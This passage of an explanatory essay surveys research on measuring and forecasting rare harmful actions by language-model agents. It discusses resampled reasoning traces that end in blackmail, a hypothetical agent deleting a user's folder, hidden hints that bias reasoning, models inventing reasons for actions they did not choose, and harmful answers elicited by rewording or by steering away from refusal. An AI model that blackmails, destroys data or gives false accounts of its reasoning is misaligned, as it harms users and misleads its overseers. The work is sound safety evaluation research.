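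The choice of base traces also limits the conclusions. All of them ended in blackmail, so they can show which steps kept the model heading toward blackmail, but they show less about why other runs ended differently. If blackmail was already 98% likely when a sentence appeared, that sentence could raise the probability by at most two percentage points. Resampling traces that ended in acceptance would show whether the same kinds of sentence influence the outcome in those runs.

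All of these measures depend on the program that compares sentences. It might treat "I should delete this folder" and "I should not delete this folder" as equivalent because they share most of their words. Macar and colleagues set the similarity threshold at the median, so whether two sentences count as alike depends partly on which other sentences are in the collection.

### Editing the reasoning

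A simpler experiment is to insert a sentence and see whether the decision changes. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail with sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns, suggested alternatives or otherwise interrupted the plan. Some were handwritten, and others came from another model or a different run of the same model. These edits are off-policy because the model probably wouldn't have written those sentences at that point. For on-policy edits, they sampled many candidates from the model at the insertion point and kept those with the intended meaning.

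Off-policy edits mostly had little effect on the blackmail rate. On-policy edits had larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail entirely. The researchers also checked how the model reacted within the next 128 characters:

| Source of the inserted sentence | Ignored | Acknowledged, same plan | Changed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% |
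| Same model, different run | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% |
| Same model, sampled at that point | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% |

The model ignored on-policy sentences less than half as often as the others, but it changed its plan almost equally often in all four cases. The large difference in final outcomes must therefore come mainly from what the new plan was or whether it lasted. If a handwritten objection fails to stop the agent from deleting a folder, we can't conclude that doubts never affect its decision. On-policy edits are harder to obtain for rare ideas, because a sentence that the model writes once in 1,000 attempts takes about 1,000 attempts to find.

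### Hints that the reasoning doesn't mention

A chain of reasoning can also omit something that affected it. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They found 40 questions for which the model gave the hinted answer more often with the hint, by at least 10 percentage points over 100 attempts. For each question, they chose one chain of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

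They then copied the first sentence of that chain into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they copied more sentences, and the increase was usually gradual. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which a hint slightly biases many steps, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. Models given a hint wrote "Wait", a common sign of reconsidering, 30% less often.

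However, part of the increase would occur without a hint. For any text that ends in answer B, the share of continuations that also end in B approaches 100% as the cut moves towards the end. The researchers chose texts that ended in the hinted answer, so the share had to rise, and only the shape of the rise is informative. Copying from unhinted texts that reached the same wrong answer would help to show how much the hint contributes. The drop in "Wait" is better evidence of the hint's influence because it comes from directly comparing reasoning with and without hints.

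### Comparing many chains of reasoning

Resampling one text intensively shows what mattered in that text. To learn what generally influences a model, Macar and colleagues resampled many texts lightly. They asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview a candidate for an IT job, using eight prompts that produced mixed answers. The résumé stayed the same, but the name suggested a Black or White man or woman. For each combination they generated 500 chains of reasoning, sampled a single continuation from every sentence, and grouped similar sentences into clusters. The effect of a cluster C is the average change in the probability of an interview after one of its sentences:

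$$\text{Effect}(C)=\mathbb{E}_{s_i\in C}\big[\,p(\text{yes}\mid s_1,\dots,s_i)-p(\text{yes}\mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})\,\big]$$

A single continuation provides very little evidence about one sentence's effect, but averaging over many similar sentences gives a usable estimate. Remarks that the candidate was overqualified strongly favoured rejection, and mentions of unrelated strengths, such as speaking Spanish, often counted against the candidate too. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier text had already determined the decision.

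Sentences that favoured an interview tended to be more common for Black women's names than for White men's, although the correlation was weak (0.25). A further analysis attributed an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions between these groups to which sentences appeared. The result was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés. The 77.5% figure doesn't come from resampling, so it may include sentences that only state a decision.

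Such clusters can also form a map of the model's reasoning. Each cluster is a point, an arrow runs from one point to another if the second follows the first in some text, and every chain of reasoning is a path. For the agent on the shared drive, a map of thousands of runs would show that most paths to deletion go through the remark about a backup. An analyst can test a map by checking how well it predicts the ending of a half-finished text. The clustering needs care, because sentence A may resemble B, and B may resemble C, even though A and C have nothing in common. Even a point on every path to deletion might only state a decision already made, like "Therefore, the answer is no", so an analyst would still have to resample there to measure its effect.

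### Asking the model why it acted

Asking the agent why it deleted the folder would take much less work, but its answer is another sampled text, generated from an input that now includes the deletion and the question. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, shows the problem with a guessing game. A user tells a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE", and later asks for the number. If the model decodes greedily until the last question and samples only its final answer, every run is in the same state until that answer. One run may still answer 7 and another 3, even though the model can't have chosen a different number in each run beforehand.

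Shkolnikov uses "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a model's later account of its action as evidence of an earlier choice, and "selection misattribution" for the mistake of treating a sampled output as the model's preference when its logits favoured something else. People could make both mistakes about an agent that deletes a folder, an action it had a 0.0008 probability of taking, and then says it judged the files obsolete.

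Still, models do form some intentions in advance. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct open prompts such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". Over 50 attempts per prompt, its choices varied much less than the same model's had before assistant training. The researchers then inserted the beginning of an answer on another topic, such as haggis, into the model's output and asked it whether someone had done so. For the five topics where detection worked reliably, the model gave the correct verdict a probability between 0.56 and 0.99.

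This verdict depends on comparing the text with information that the model stored while reading the question. When the researchers replaced that information with the version from a prompt about haggis, the probability fell below 0.01 for four of the five topics and to 0.16 for the other. They could also make the model disown an answer that it had written freely. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar experiment with Claude Opus 4.1. When researchers forced the model to answer with an unrelated word, it usually said that the word was an accident. When they first added the internal pattern for that word to the model's earlier activations, it more often said that it had meant the word, and it made up a reason.

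Even without such interference, models often fail to recognise text that isn't theirs. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* by asking Claude Opus 4.5 directly. It detected 9–35% of insertions that contradicted its preferences, depending on their position, and raised no false alarms. With the most helpful prompt, it detected 95% of insertions in its reasoning.

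Models seldom mention such changes unprompted. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, replaced every "the" with an unrelated word as 19 open-weight models wrote. In all 19, the following tokens became more surprising on average, so the change affected the models' predictions. But fewer than 0.1% of replies mentioned that a word had been substituted. After "rowboat" appeared in one answer, the model apologised and said it had meant to write "That's all!"

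People make similar mistakes. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers handed people a photograph of a face they had not chosen. At most 26% noticed the swap, and the rest gave reasons for choosing that face.

In these experiments, researchers placed the improbable words instead of letting the sampler draw them. A standard language model receives the same tokens in both cases and, apart from rounding, computes the same logits afterwards. It can detect that a word was unlikely, but not whether the sampler or a researcher put it there. An agent might therefore disown a deletion that its own policy produced, or invent a reason for it. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms, but the test used questions that the model answered consistently, so the result offers little reassurance here.

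Asking the agent whether it would do the same again doesn't solve the problem. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that a model tended to stick to an earlier answer when it saw the answer as its own, but not when the researchers attributed it to another model. A better test is to run the agent many times on the same folder, without any record of the deletion, and see what it does.

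### How many continuations are enough?

Resampling avoids relying on the model's own account, but it takes a lot of computation. Sampling 100 continuations for each sentence of a 50-sentence text means generating 5,000 continuations. The token-by-token analysis of GPT-3.5 used about a million tokens and cost roughly two dollars per answer, and *Forking Fast* used 1.77 billion tokens for 100 questions and two models. Macar and colleagues consider their method more suitable for later analysis than for monitoring a model while it runs.

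A hundred continuations are enough to detect large changes in common outcomes. For an outcome with a 50% probability, the standard error is five percentage points. But an outcome with a 1% probability has a 37% chance of never appearing, and one with a 0.08% probability has a 92% chance. If no deletions appear in 100 continuations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

Suppose a sentence raises the probability of deletion from 0.0001 to 0.0008. If we sample 100 continuations from just before the sentence and 100 from just after it, there is a 91% chance that neither batch contains a deletion, so the sentence would seem to have no effect. If deletions appear only in the continuations without the sentence, the importance formula gives infinity unless the analyst adjusts the counts. Even with 10,000 continuations in each batch, we would expect only one deletion before the sentence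 and eight after it, so comparing such small probabilities requires methods that don't depend on the rare outcome appearing in the samples.

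## How is the probability of an action too rare to observe estimated?

Suppose testers run an agent n times and it never deletes a folder. If the true probability of deletion is p, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. With 95% confidence, the testers can rule out any p that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ for a small p gives the upper bound

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

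Bringing the bound down to 0.0008 therefore takes about 3,750 runs without a deletion. Measuring a rate takes more runs than bounding it. For a standard error of 10% of the rate, testers need to see about a hundred deletions, which takes about 125,000 runs if the probability is 0.0008 and 100 billion if it is one in a billion.

Computing the probability of a single action on a known input doesn't require sampling. One pass through the network gives the probability of deletion, even if it is one in a billion. The probability of one exact text is also easy to compute, because it is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

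The probability of an action is hard to calculate when the action can happen in many ways. An agent that reasons before acting can arrive at a deletion through a vast number of different texts, and the probability of deletion is the sum of their probabilities. GPT-2 Small, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, can write about $10^{47}$ different ten-token texts (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*). The same problem arises when the input varies, since the probability that an agent deletes a user's folder is an average over all the folders users might have.

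### Importance sampling

The standard remedy is to sample from a different distribution, in which the event is common, and correct for the difference afterwards. Let p(x) be the original probability of a text or input x, and q(x) its probability under the substitute distribution, called the proposal. If h(x) is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the probability of the event is

$$P=\sum_x p(x)\,h(x)=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)$$

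The expression on the right averages over samples from the proposal q, counting each occurrence of the event as p(x)/q(x), its importance weight. If a text is a thousand times as likely under q as under p, its weight is 1/1000.

Suppose the agent on the shared drive deletes a folder only after writing "This looks like an automatic backup". It writes this in one run out of 10,000 and then deletes the folder 60% of the time, so P is 0.00006. A thousand ordinary runs would most likely contain no deletion. We then alter the agent to write the remark in half of its runs, and give each run with the remark a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If 300 of 1,000 altered runs end in deletion, the estimate is 300 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.00006. The standard error is about 5% of the estimate, and ordinary sampling would need about seven million runs to match that.

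The estimate is right on average as long as the proposal gives some probability to every way the event can happen, but nearly every individual estimate can still be wrong. Suppose the agent in the example has another route to deletion. Once in 10,000 runs, it writes "The user wants everything gone" and again deletes the folder 60% of the time. The true probability of deletion is now 0.00012. If the altered agent writes this sentence only once in 100,000 runs, nearly every batch of 1,000 runs will miss it and give an estimate of about 0.00006, half the true value. About one batch in 170 will include such a deletion, with a weight of 10, and give an estimate 84 times the true value. The investigators couldn't tell from a typical batch that they had missed a route.

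The ideal proposal would produce only texts in which the event happens, in their original proportions. Every weight would then equal P, and a single sample would be enough. But building this proposal requires knowing P, so practical methods approximate the ideal proposal.

### Learning from agents that fail more often

A good proposal has to favour the situations in which the agent fails, and these are hard to learn from an agent that rarely fails. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) therefore used records from earlier in the agent's training, when it failed more often. One of their agents drove a simulated car and failed if it hit a wall, and another controlled a simulated humanoid body and failed if it fell over. They trained a network to predict the probability of failure from the starting situation (the shape of the track or the pose of the body) and the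 stage of training. They then tested the finished agent mostly in situations the network rated as risky, and weighted the results.

With a perfect predictor, the best proposal multiplies each situation's usual probability by a factor proportional to the square root of its failure probability. A track on which the car crashes 1% of the time is 100 times as dangerous as one on which it crashes 0.01% of the time, but its factor should be only ten times as large. The square root matters because the outcome on a given track still depends on chance that the testers can't control, including any randomness in the agent's own actions.

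| Task | Runs to find one failure (random / guided) | Runs to estimate the failure rate (random / guided) |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 / 5 | 11,000 / 750 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 / 33 | 510,000 / 15,000 |

The figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents. Estimation counted as successful if the estimate fell within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. The humanoid agent had trained for about 300,000 runs, and the same number of random tests would still have had a 6.5% chance of finding no failure.

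Guided testing reduced the testing needed much more when the aim was to find a failure than when it was to estimate a failure rate, because a search can stop at the first failure while an estimate has to cover every kind of failure. The method also assumes that the finished agent fails in similar ways to its earlier versions. If training had replaced the old failures with a new kind, the predictor would direct the tests to the wrong places. Uesato and colleagues therefore suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at worst doubles the number of tests.

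### Rare outputs from random inputs

To compare estimation methods, researchers need rare events whose probabilities they already know. Wu and Hilton (2024) created such a test in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, using three small language models with one, two and four layers. The models decode greedily, so only the input is random. Each method estimates the probability that a random input makes the model output a given target token.

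Wu and Hilton's quantity is different from the probability of sampling the token. If the agent on the shared drive gave deletion a probability of 0.0008 for every folder, deletion would never be its most probable action, and their quantity would be zero. An agent that samples its actions would still delete one folder in 1,250 on average.

They used eight kinds of input, including hexadecimal strings, random English words and pieces of Python code, and drew each token independently of the others. To get reference values, they ran each model on $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) inputs of each kind. They then chose target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, usually 256 for each model and kind of input. The estimation methods were limited to about $2^{16}$ (65,536) runs of the model. With that many random inputs, a token with a probability of $10^{-9}$ has about one chance in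 15,000 of appearing.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) still draws each input token independently but makes helpful tokens more likely:

$$q_i(x_i)\propto p_i(x_i)\,e^{s_i(x_i)/T}$$

Here $s_i(x_i)$ is a gradient-based estimate of how much the token $x_i$ in position i raises the target's logit on average. T controls how strongly the proposal favours such tokens and is unrelated to the sampler's temperature. Because ITGIS treats positions separately, it can miss combinations of tokens, such as when the target has the highest logit only if the last two tokens match.

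Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole input by the target's actual logit, $M_t(x)$:

$$q(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{M_t(x)/T}$$

This distribution can't be sampled directly, so MHIS takes a random walk through possible inputs. At each step it proposes replacing one token, guided by gradients, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the frequency of visits to each input match the distribution in the long run. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal step from an algorithm for finding jailbreaks.

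### Extrapolating from activations

The other two methods record the model's activations (its internal values) or logits on ordinary inputs, fit a distribution to them and extrapolate into its tail. Wu and Hilton call this activation extrapolation. It doesn't require finding an input on which the target has the highest logit. The simpler version, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), measures the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, assumes the gap follows a bell curve, and estimates how often it would shrink to zero.

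Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) takes the activations from which the model computes its logits and splits them into the part along one chosen direction and the remainder. It then combines the directional part from each input with the remainder from every input, which turns 65,536 real sets of activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. QLD estimates the target's probability as the share of these artificial sets that would give the target the highest logit.

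For example, suppose the target ranks first exactly when the directional part and the remainder are both unusually large, and each is large for 1% of inputs. If the two parts are independent, both are large for one input in 10,000, so a sample of 1,000 inputs probably contains no such case. But the sample contains about ten large directional parts and ten large remainders. QLD pairs every directional part with every remainder, so about 100 of the million pairs succeed, and it correctly estimates the probability as 0.0001. If the two parts were never large together, QLD would still return 0.0001, although the true probability would be zero.

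### Scoring the estimates

For a true probability P and an estimate $\hat P$, Wu and Hilton score the error with the Itakura–Saito loss,

$$L=\frac{P}{\hat P}-\ln\frac{P}{\hat P}-1$$

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio between the estimate and the true probability, so an error by a given factor counts as much at $10^{-9}$ as at $10^{-5}$. The loss is 1.40 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.70 for one ten times too low. It would be infinite for an estimate of zero, which several methods often returned. Wu and Hilton therefore passed each method's estimates through a fitted curve that raised zeros to a small positive number. They fitted the curve for each token using the known probabilities of the other tokens.

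The table shows the average loss over the eight kinds of input. The first row represents plain sampling and uses the best single number for all tokens.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, but none of the methods was precise. Overestimating every probability elevenfold, or underestimating every one almost fourfold, would give a loss of about 1.48. MHIS overtook ITGIS as the models grew, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. Losses also varied widely between inputs. In the four-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 and ITGIS 2.30 on prompts that pair letters with words beginning with them, while ITGIS did better on Spanish text.

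QLD improved when Wu and Hilton gave it many more samples, but it levelled off at a result still worse than importance sampling, so the main problem must be its independence assumption. They remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling fails when nobody can find a triggering input. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Finding an input with a chosen hash is practically impossible, but if we treat the hash as random, the probability of getting the chosen one is $2^{-256}$.

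### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, return to the same models and inputs with another method based on activations. Instead of recombining parts of different activations, as QLD does, it gradually changes whole sets of activations, guided by a fitted distribution. The method gives each set a score s, the target's logit minus the highest other logit, so the target comes out on top when s reaches zero. A series of rising thresholds $L_1 < \dots < L_K = 0$ then breaks the rare event into steps:

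$$P(s\ge 0)=P(s\ge L_1)\times P(s\ge L_2\mid s\ge L_1)\times\dots\times P(s\ge L_K\mid s\ge L_{K-1})$$

This approach, called multilevel splitting, comes from physics. Parulekar and Liu apply it to a population of 2,000 sets of activations:

1. Set the threshold so that about 40% of the population score above it.
2. Discard the rest and replace them with copies of the survivors.
3. Move the copies at random, rejecting any move that falls below the threshold, so that they spread out according to a distribution fitted to ordinary activations.
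4. Repeat until the threshold reaches zero, then multiply the surviving shares together.

If 40% of samples survive at each step, about 23 steps are enough to reach a probability of one in a billion. The random moves are easier to make with activations because activations, unlike text, can change by tiny amounts.

The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the fitted distribution matches real activations. Like QLD, the method assumes independence. It transforms the activations to remove correlations between their dimensions, then treats all the dimensions as independent. The shape of the distribution's tails also matters. In a check on hexadecimal inputs with 12 target tokens, the heavy-tailed distribution used in the main experiments gave an estimate at least a thousand times too low for one token, while a bell curve did so for 11.

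### When the penalty decides the winner

Parulekar and Liu also object to the fitted curve in the earlier comparison, because in practice nobody has the known answers needed to fit it. They score raw estimates instead, with a loss that stays finite at zero:

$$L=P^{\alpha-2}\int_P^{\hat P}\frac{x-P}{(x+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dx$$

The small constant ε prevents an infinite loss, and α sets how heavily underestimates are penalized. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low gives about the same loss as one ten times too high. At α = 2, the low estimate gives almost five times the loss of the high one. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula becomes the Itakura–Saito loss. Loss values can be compared only when they use the same α.

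| Method | α = 1.5 (1 / 2 / 4 layers) | α = 2 (1 / 2 / 4 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Multilevel splitting | 17 / 51 / 28 | 670 / 20,500 / 4,547 |
| QLD | 67 / 54 / 47 | 8 / 2,017 / 857 |
| ITGIS | 225 / 443 / 707 | 83,800 / 338,000 / 538,000 |
| MHIS | 456 / 453 / 380 | 312,000 / 285,000 / 279,000 |

Splitting wins or roughly ties when the penalties are even, and QLD wins when underestimates cost more, because QLD tends to guess too high. The importance-sampling methods, which won in Wu and Hilton's comparison, now come last. Their many zeros count in full here, whereas the fitted curve had replaced them with something reasonable. (Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the code for QLD, which improved its results.)

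The reference values are uncertain. A token with a probability of $10^{-9}$ is the top-ranked token for only about four of 4.3 billion inputs, so its estimated probability has a standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed tokens with fewer than 20 occurrences, splitting no longer consistently beat QLD at α = 1.5. It kept its lead in all three models for tokens with 50 to 200 occurrences, or probabilities of roughly one to five in 100 million. Splitting was also slow, taking 408 seconds per token on the two-layer model, compared with 132 for MHIS, 72 for ITGIS and 1.3 for QLD.

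Parulekar and Liu suggest that a cautious auditor may prefer a method that overestimates the probability. An auditor could instead take a less biased estimate and add an explicit safety margin, which readers can see and question. The margin would have to be large, because in repeated tests the splitting method's errors varied between tokens with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, depending on the model and the inputs. For QLD the range was 0.6 to 1.8.

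### What the methods explain

Importance sampling also produces examples of the event, and their weights show which routes lead to it most often in the original agent. In a million runs of the altered agent from the earlier example, about 300,000 deletions would follow the remark about a backup and about six would follow "The user wants everything gone". Each deletion in the first group has a weight of 0.0002, and each in the second has a weight of 10. Both groups therefore add up to 60, so each route accounts for half of the original agent's deletions, although the second would be negligible in a simple count.

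In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) distinguish between estimating how often rare outputs occur and exploring what they look like. They used a small model trained on children's stories and searched for continuations that a readability formula rates as very difficult. Many of the most extreme continuations repeated a single syllable dozens of times, and the formula treats these repetitions as very long words. Repeated tokens may therefore be an easily computed warning sign, because a program can count them while the model is still writing, whereas the readability score needs several complete sentences.

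Activation extrapolation gives a probability estimate, and QLD also gives a direction. This is the direction of the smallest change in the activations, relative to how much they normally vary, that would rank the target first. An analyst can investigate which inputs move the activations in that direction, but QLD doesn't supply such an input. Multilevel splitting ends with activations that rank the target first, although there may be no text that produces them.

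Importance sampling and extrapolation also differ in how developers could use their estimates to make a model safer. Wu and Hilton observe that training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate amounts to adversarial training, in which developers find inputs that cause the behaviour and train the model on them. Training it to lower an extrapolated estimate might suppress the behaviour even when nobody can find inputs that cause it, though Wu and Hilton haven't tested this.

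### From single tokens to sampled behaviour

Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a filter can easily block a single forbidden token. The behaviour that worries people usually takes many sampled steps. The rankings above come from models with at most four layers and inputs of random tokens, so they are weak evidence of which method would work best on a deployed agent.

The importance-sampling formula still holds for long texts, but the weights are harder to control because the ratios for individual tokens multiply. If the altered model makes each of 100 tokens 10% more likely, the text's weight is about 1/13,800. Small differences between texts can therefore produce very large differences in weight, and a few texts can dominate the estimate. For an agent that uses tools, the weight includes only the agent's own tokens, because the probabilities of the environment's responses are the same under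 both versions of the agent and cancel out.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies importance sampling to complete answers generated at a temperature of 1. The researchers made a model less likely to refuse by adding a vector to its activations. They kept the modified model close to the original by mixing the two models' token probabilities or by switching back to the original after the first few tokens. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around $10^{-4}$. Overall, they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than with plain sampling.

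They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording had large effects. One rewording of a question about spreading xenophobia raised Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer from about one in a million to 0.19. However, they checked their method against only 10,000 ordinary samples per question, too few to confirm a probability as low as one in a million.

Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events, with probabilities as low as $10^{-9}$ and independent reference values. They fine-tuned the model to make the event more likely, with a penalty that limits how far the new model departs from the original. For events with probabilities between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$, this method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2 Small, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude,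 or a factor of about 16. But these events were only the presence of particular tokens in a text, which is much easier to define and train towards than a harmful plan.

Splitting also works on text that a model is still writing. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that pauses the model at intervals, sorts the unfinished texts into groups and gives more continuations to the groups that seem closer to the rare event. For example, 100 unfinished texts might each have a weight of 0.01, and two of them might seem to be heading for a deletion. The method could then continue 50 copies drawn from those two and 50 drawn from the other 98. Each group keeps its total weight, so each promising copy has a weight of 0.0004 and each of the others has a weight of 0.0196. If ten promising copies end in deletion and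 none of the others do, the estimated probability of deletion is 10 × 0.0004 = 0.004.

All the text comes from the original model, so there are no ratios to multiply. The estimate is right on average however the method groups the texts, but good groups make it more precise. Liu and colleagues use the model's internal activations to guide the grouping, because these can indicate early whether an answer will be unsafe.

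The approach works best when the event builds up gradually. If the agent writes the remark about a backup once in 10,000 runs and nothing earlier hints at it, there is only a 1% chance that any of 100 unfinished texts contains it. If none does, there is nothing to copy. An altered model can make such a remark common, but only if the investigators already know about the remark or their training procedure finds it.

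Mistakes by the model that judges whether a text is harmful also matter more when the behaviour is rare. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, behaviour with a true probability of one in a million will appear about a hundred times as common as it is, and more efficient sampling will not correct this.

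## How does a rare action become likely over many decisions?

The chance that an agent takes a rare action at least once depends on how many decisions it makes. If the agent on the shared drive deletes a folder with probability p and its decisions are independent, a clean record over n such folders again has probability $(1-p)^n$, so

$$P(\text{at least one deletion}) = 1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-np}$$

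The table applies this to the deletion probabilities at the three temperatures from earlier.

| Temperature | Deletion in one decision | At least one deletion in 1,000 decisions | Decisions needed for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0000008 | 0.08% | about 849,000 |
| 1 | 0.0008 | 55% | 864 |
| 1.5 | 0.0074 | 99.9% | 94 |

While np is small, the chance of at least one deletion grows in proportion to the number of decisions. It levels off later because some runs contain several deletions. At T = 1, a run of 1,000 decisions contains 0.8 deletions on average. Of these runs, 45% contain none, 36% contain one, and 19% contain two or more.

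Compounding also changes what we can explain. Hempel required an explanation to make the event it explains probable, and at T = 1 a deletion at any single decision is too unlikely to meet that requirement. But the logits and the number of decisions together give a 55% chance that the agent deletes some folder, which is enough if "probable" means more than one half. They explain why the agent deleted a folder at some point, but not why it deleted this one.

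### When decisions depend on each other

The sampler draws a new random number for each decision, but the probabilities can all depend on the same earlier event. Suppose the agent begins each session of 1,000 folders by writing a plan. With probability 0.0008 the plan is to clear the drive, and the agent then deletes every folder. Otherwise it deletes none. Each folder still has a 0.0008 chance of deletion, and a session still averages 0.8 deletions. But the chance of any deletion in a session is now 0.08% instead of 55%, and when it happens, the agent deletes all 1,000 folders.

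This kind of dependence also weakens the evidence from tests. If the agent spares 1,000 folders in one session, that is one observation of its plan, not 1,000. Zhao (2026) similarly warns in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that 2,000 dependent observations can contain far less information than 2,000 independent trials.

One harmful step can also make further ones more likely. Suppose an agent deletes each folder with probability 0.0008 until its first deletion, and with probability 0.1 once its record contains a deletion. The chance of at least one deletion in 1,000 folders is still 55%, because the probability stays the same until the first one. But the average number of deletions is about 32, compared with 0.8 if the probability had stayed at 0.0008. The first deletion was an unlikely draw, while most of the later ones happened because of the record, so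 they need different explanations. Stopping the agent after its first deletion would prevent nearly all the damage.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found this pattern in ordinary mistakes. They gave language models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. If every step were independent and 99% accurate, a model would have a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without error. In practice, accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, they rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong. Models, even very large ones, were less accurate at turn 100 when more of their earlier answers were wrong. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

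*History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) studied harmful actions rather than mistakes in addition. It gave 17 models a record of three harmful actions and found that whether they continued to act harmfully depended heavily on the model and its instructions.

### Forecasting the worst of many queries

The compounding formula works even when the probability varies between decisions, but we need to know those probabilities. A deployed model receives far more queries than anyone can test, so we can't measure them all directly. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to extrapolate from a small test to a much larger deployment.

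They start from a query's elicitation probability, $p(x)$, which is the chance that a sampled answer to query x shows a certain behaviour. For deletion, the elicitation probability of the folder in the running example is 0.0008. A single test run would almost certainly record no deletion, but the elicitation probability also shows how close the agent came to one. Jones and colleagues use it to define three measures of risk for n queries $x_1,\dots,x_n$:

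- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among them, $\max_i p(x_i)$.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of all queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold τ, $P_x\big(p(x)>\tau\big)$.
- Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one answer shows the behaviour when the model answers each query once, $1-\prod_i\big(1-p(x_i)\big)$.

Suppose 999 folders have an elicitation probability of 0.0001 and one has 0.3. The worst-query risk is 0.3, the behaviour frequency for a threshold of 0.2 is one in 1,000, and the aggregate risk is 37%.

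All three measures can be forecast from the upper tail of the elicitation probabilities. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that one query in n reaches:

$$P_x\big(p(x)\ge Q(n)\big)=\frac{1}{n}$$

Jones and colleagues use $Q(n)$ to forecast the worst-query risk among $n$ queries. Testing 1,000 queries gives a rough value for $Q(1{,}000)$, but they have to extrapolate to estimate $Q(100{,}000)$.

To do this, they convert each probability to a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which keeps the order of the queries but can take any value. They then rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three families of distributions. One is the Gumbel family, which also supplies the noise in a Gumbel-max sampler. For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β, the chance of exceeding a high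 value ψ is

$$S(\psi)=1-\exp\!\big(-e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}\big)\approx e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}$$

The logarithm of this chance is a straight line in ψ. The same is true of the tail of the individual scores if their maxima tend towards a Gumbel distribution. The forecast therefore takes four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability of every test query and convert it to a score.
2. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each is. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest represents about one query in 1,000 and the tenth highest about one in 100.
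3. Fit a straight line, $\ln S=a\psi+b$, to these ten points.
4. Set S to 1/n, solve for the score, $\psi=-(\ln n+b)/a$, and convert it back to a probability.

On this line, every tenfold increase in n multiplies $-\ln p$ by the same factor. For example, if one query in 100 reaches a probability of $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 reaches $10^{-4}$, the factor is 2/3. The forecast probability for the worst query is then 0.002 among 10,000 queries, 0.017 among 100,000 and 0.065 among a million.

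Jones and colleagues justify the Gumbel family by analogy with training, where a model's loss falls predictably with more optimisation. Picking the worst of a growing number of queries is also a kind of optimisation. The analogy doesn't prove that the line continues, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

### How accurate the forecasts were

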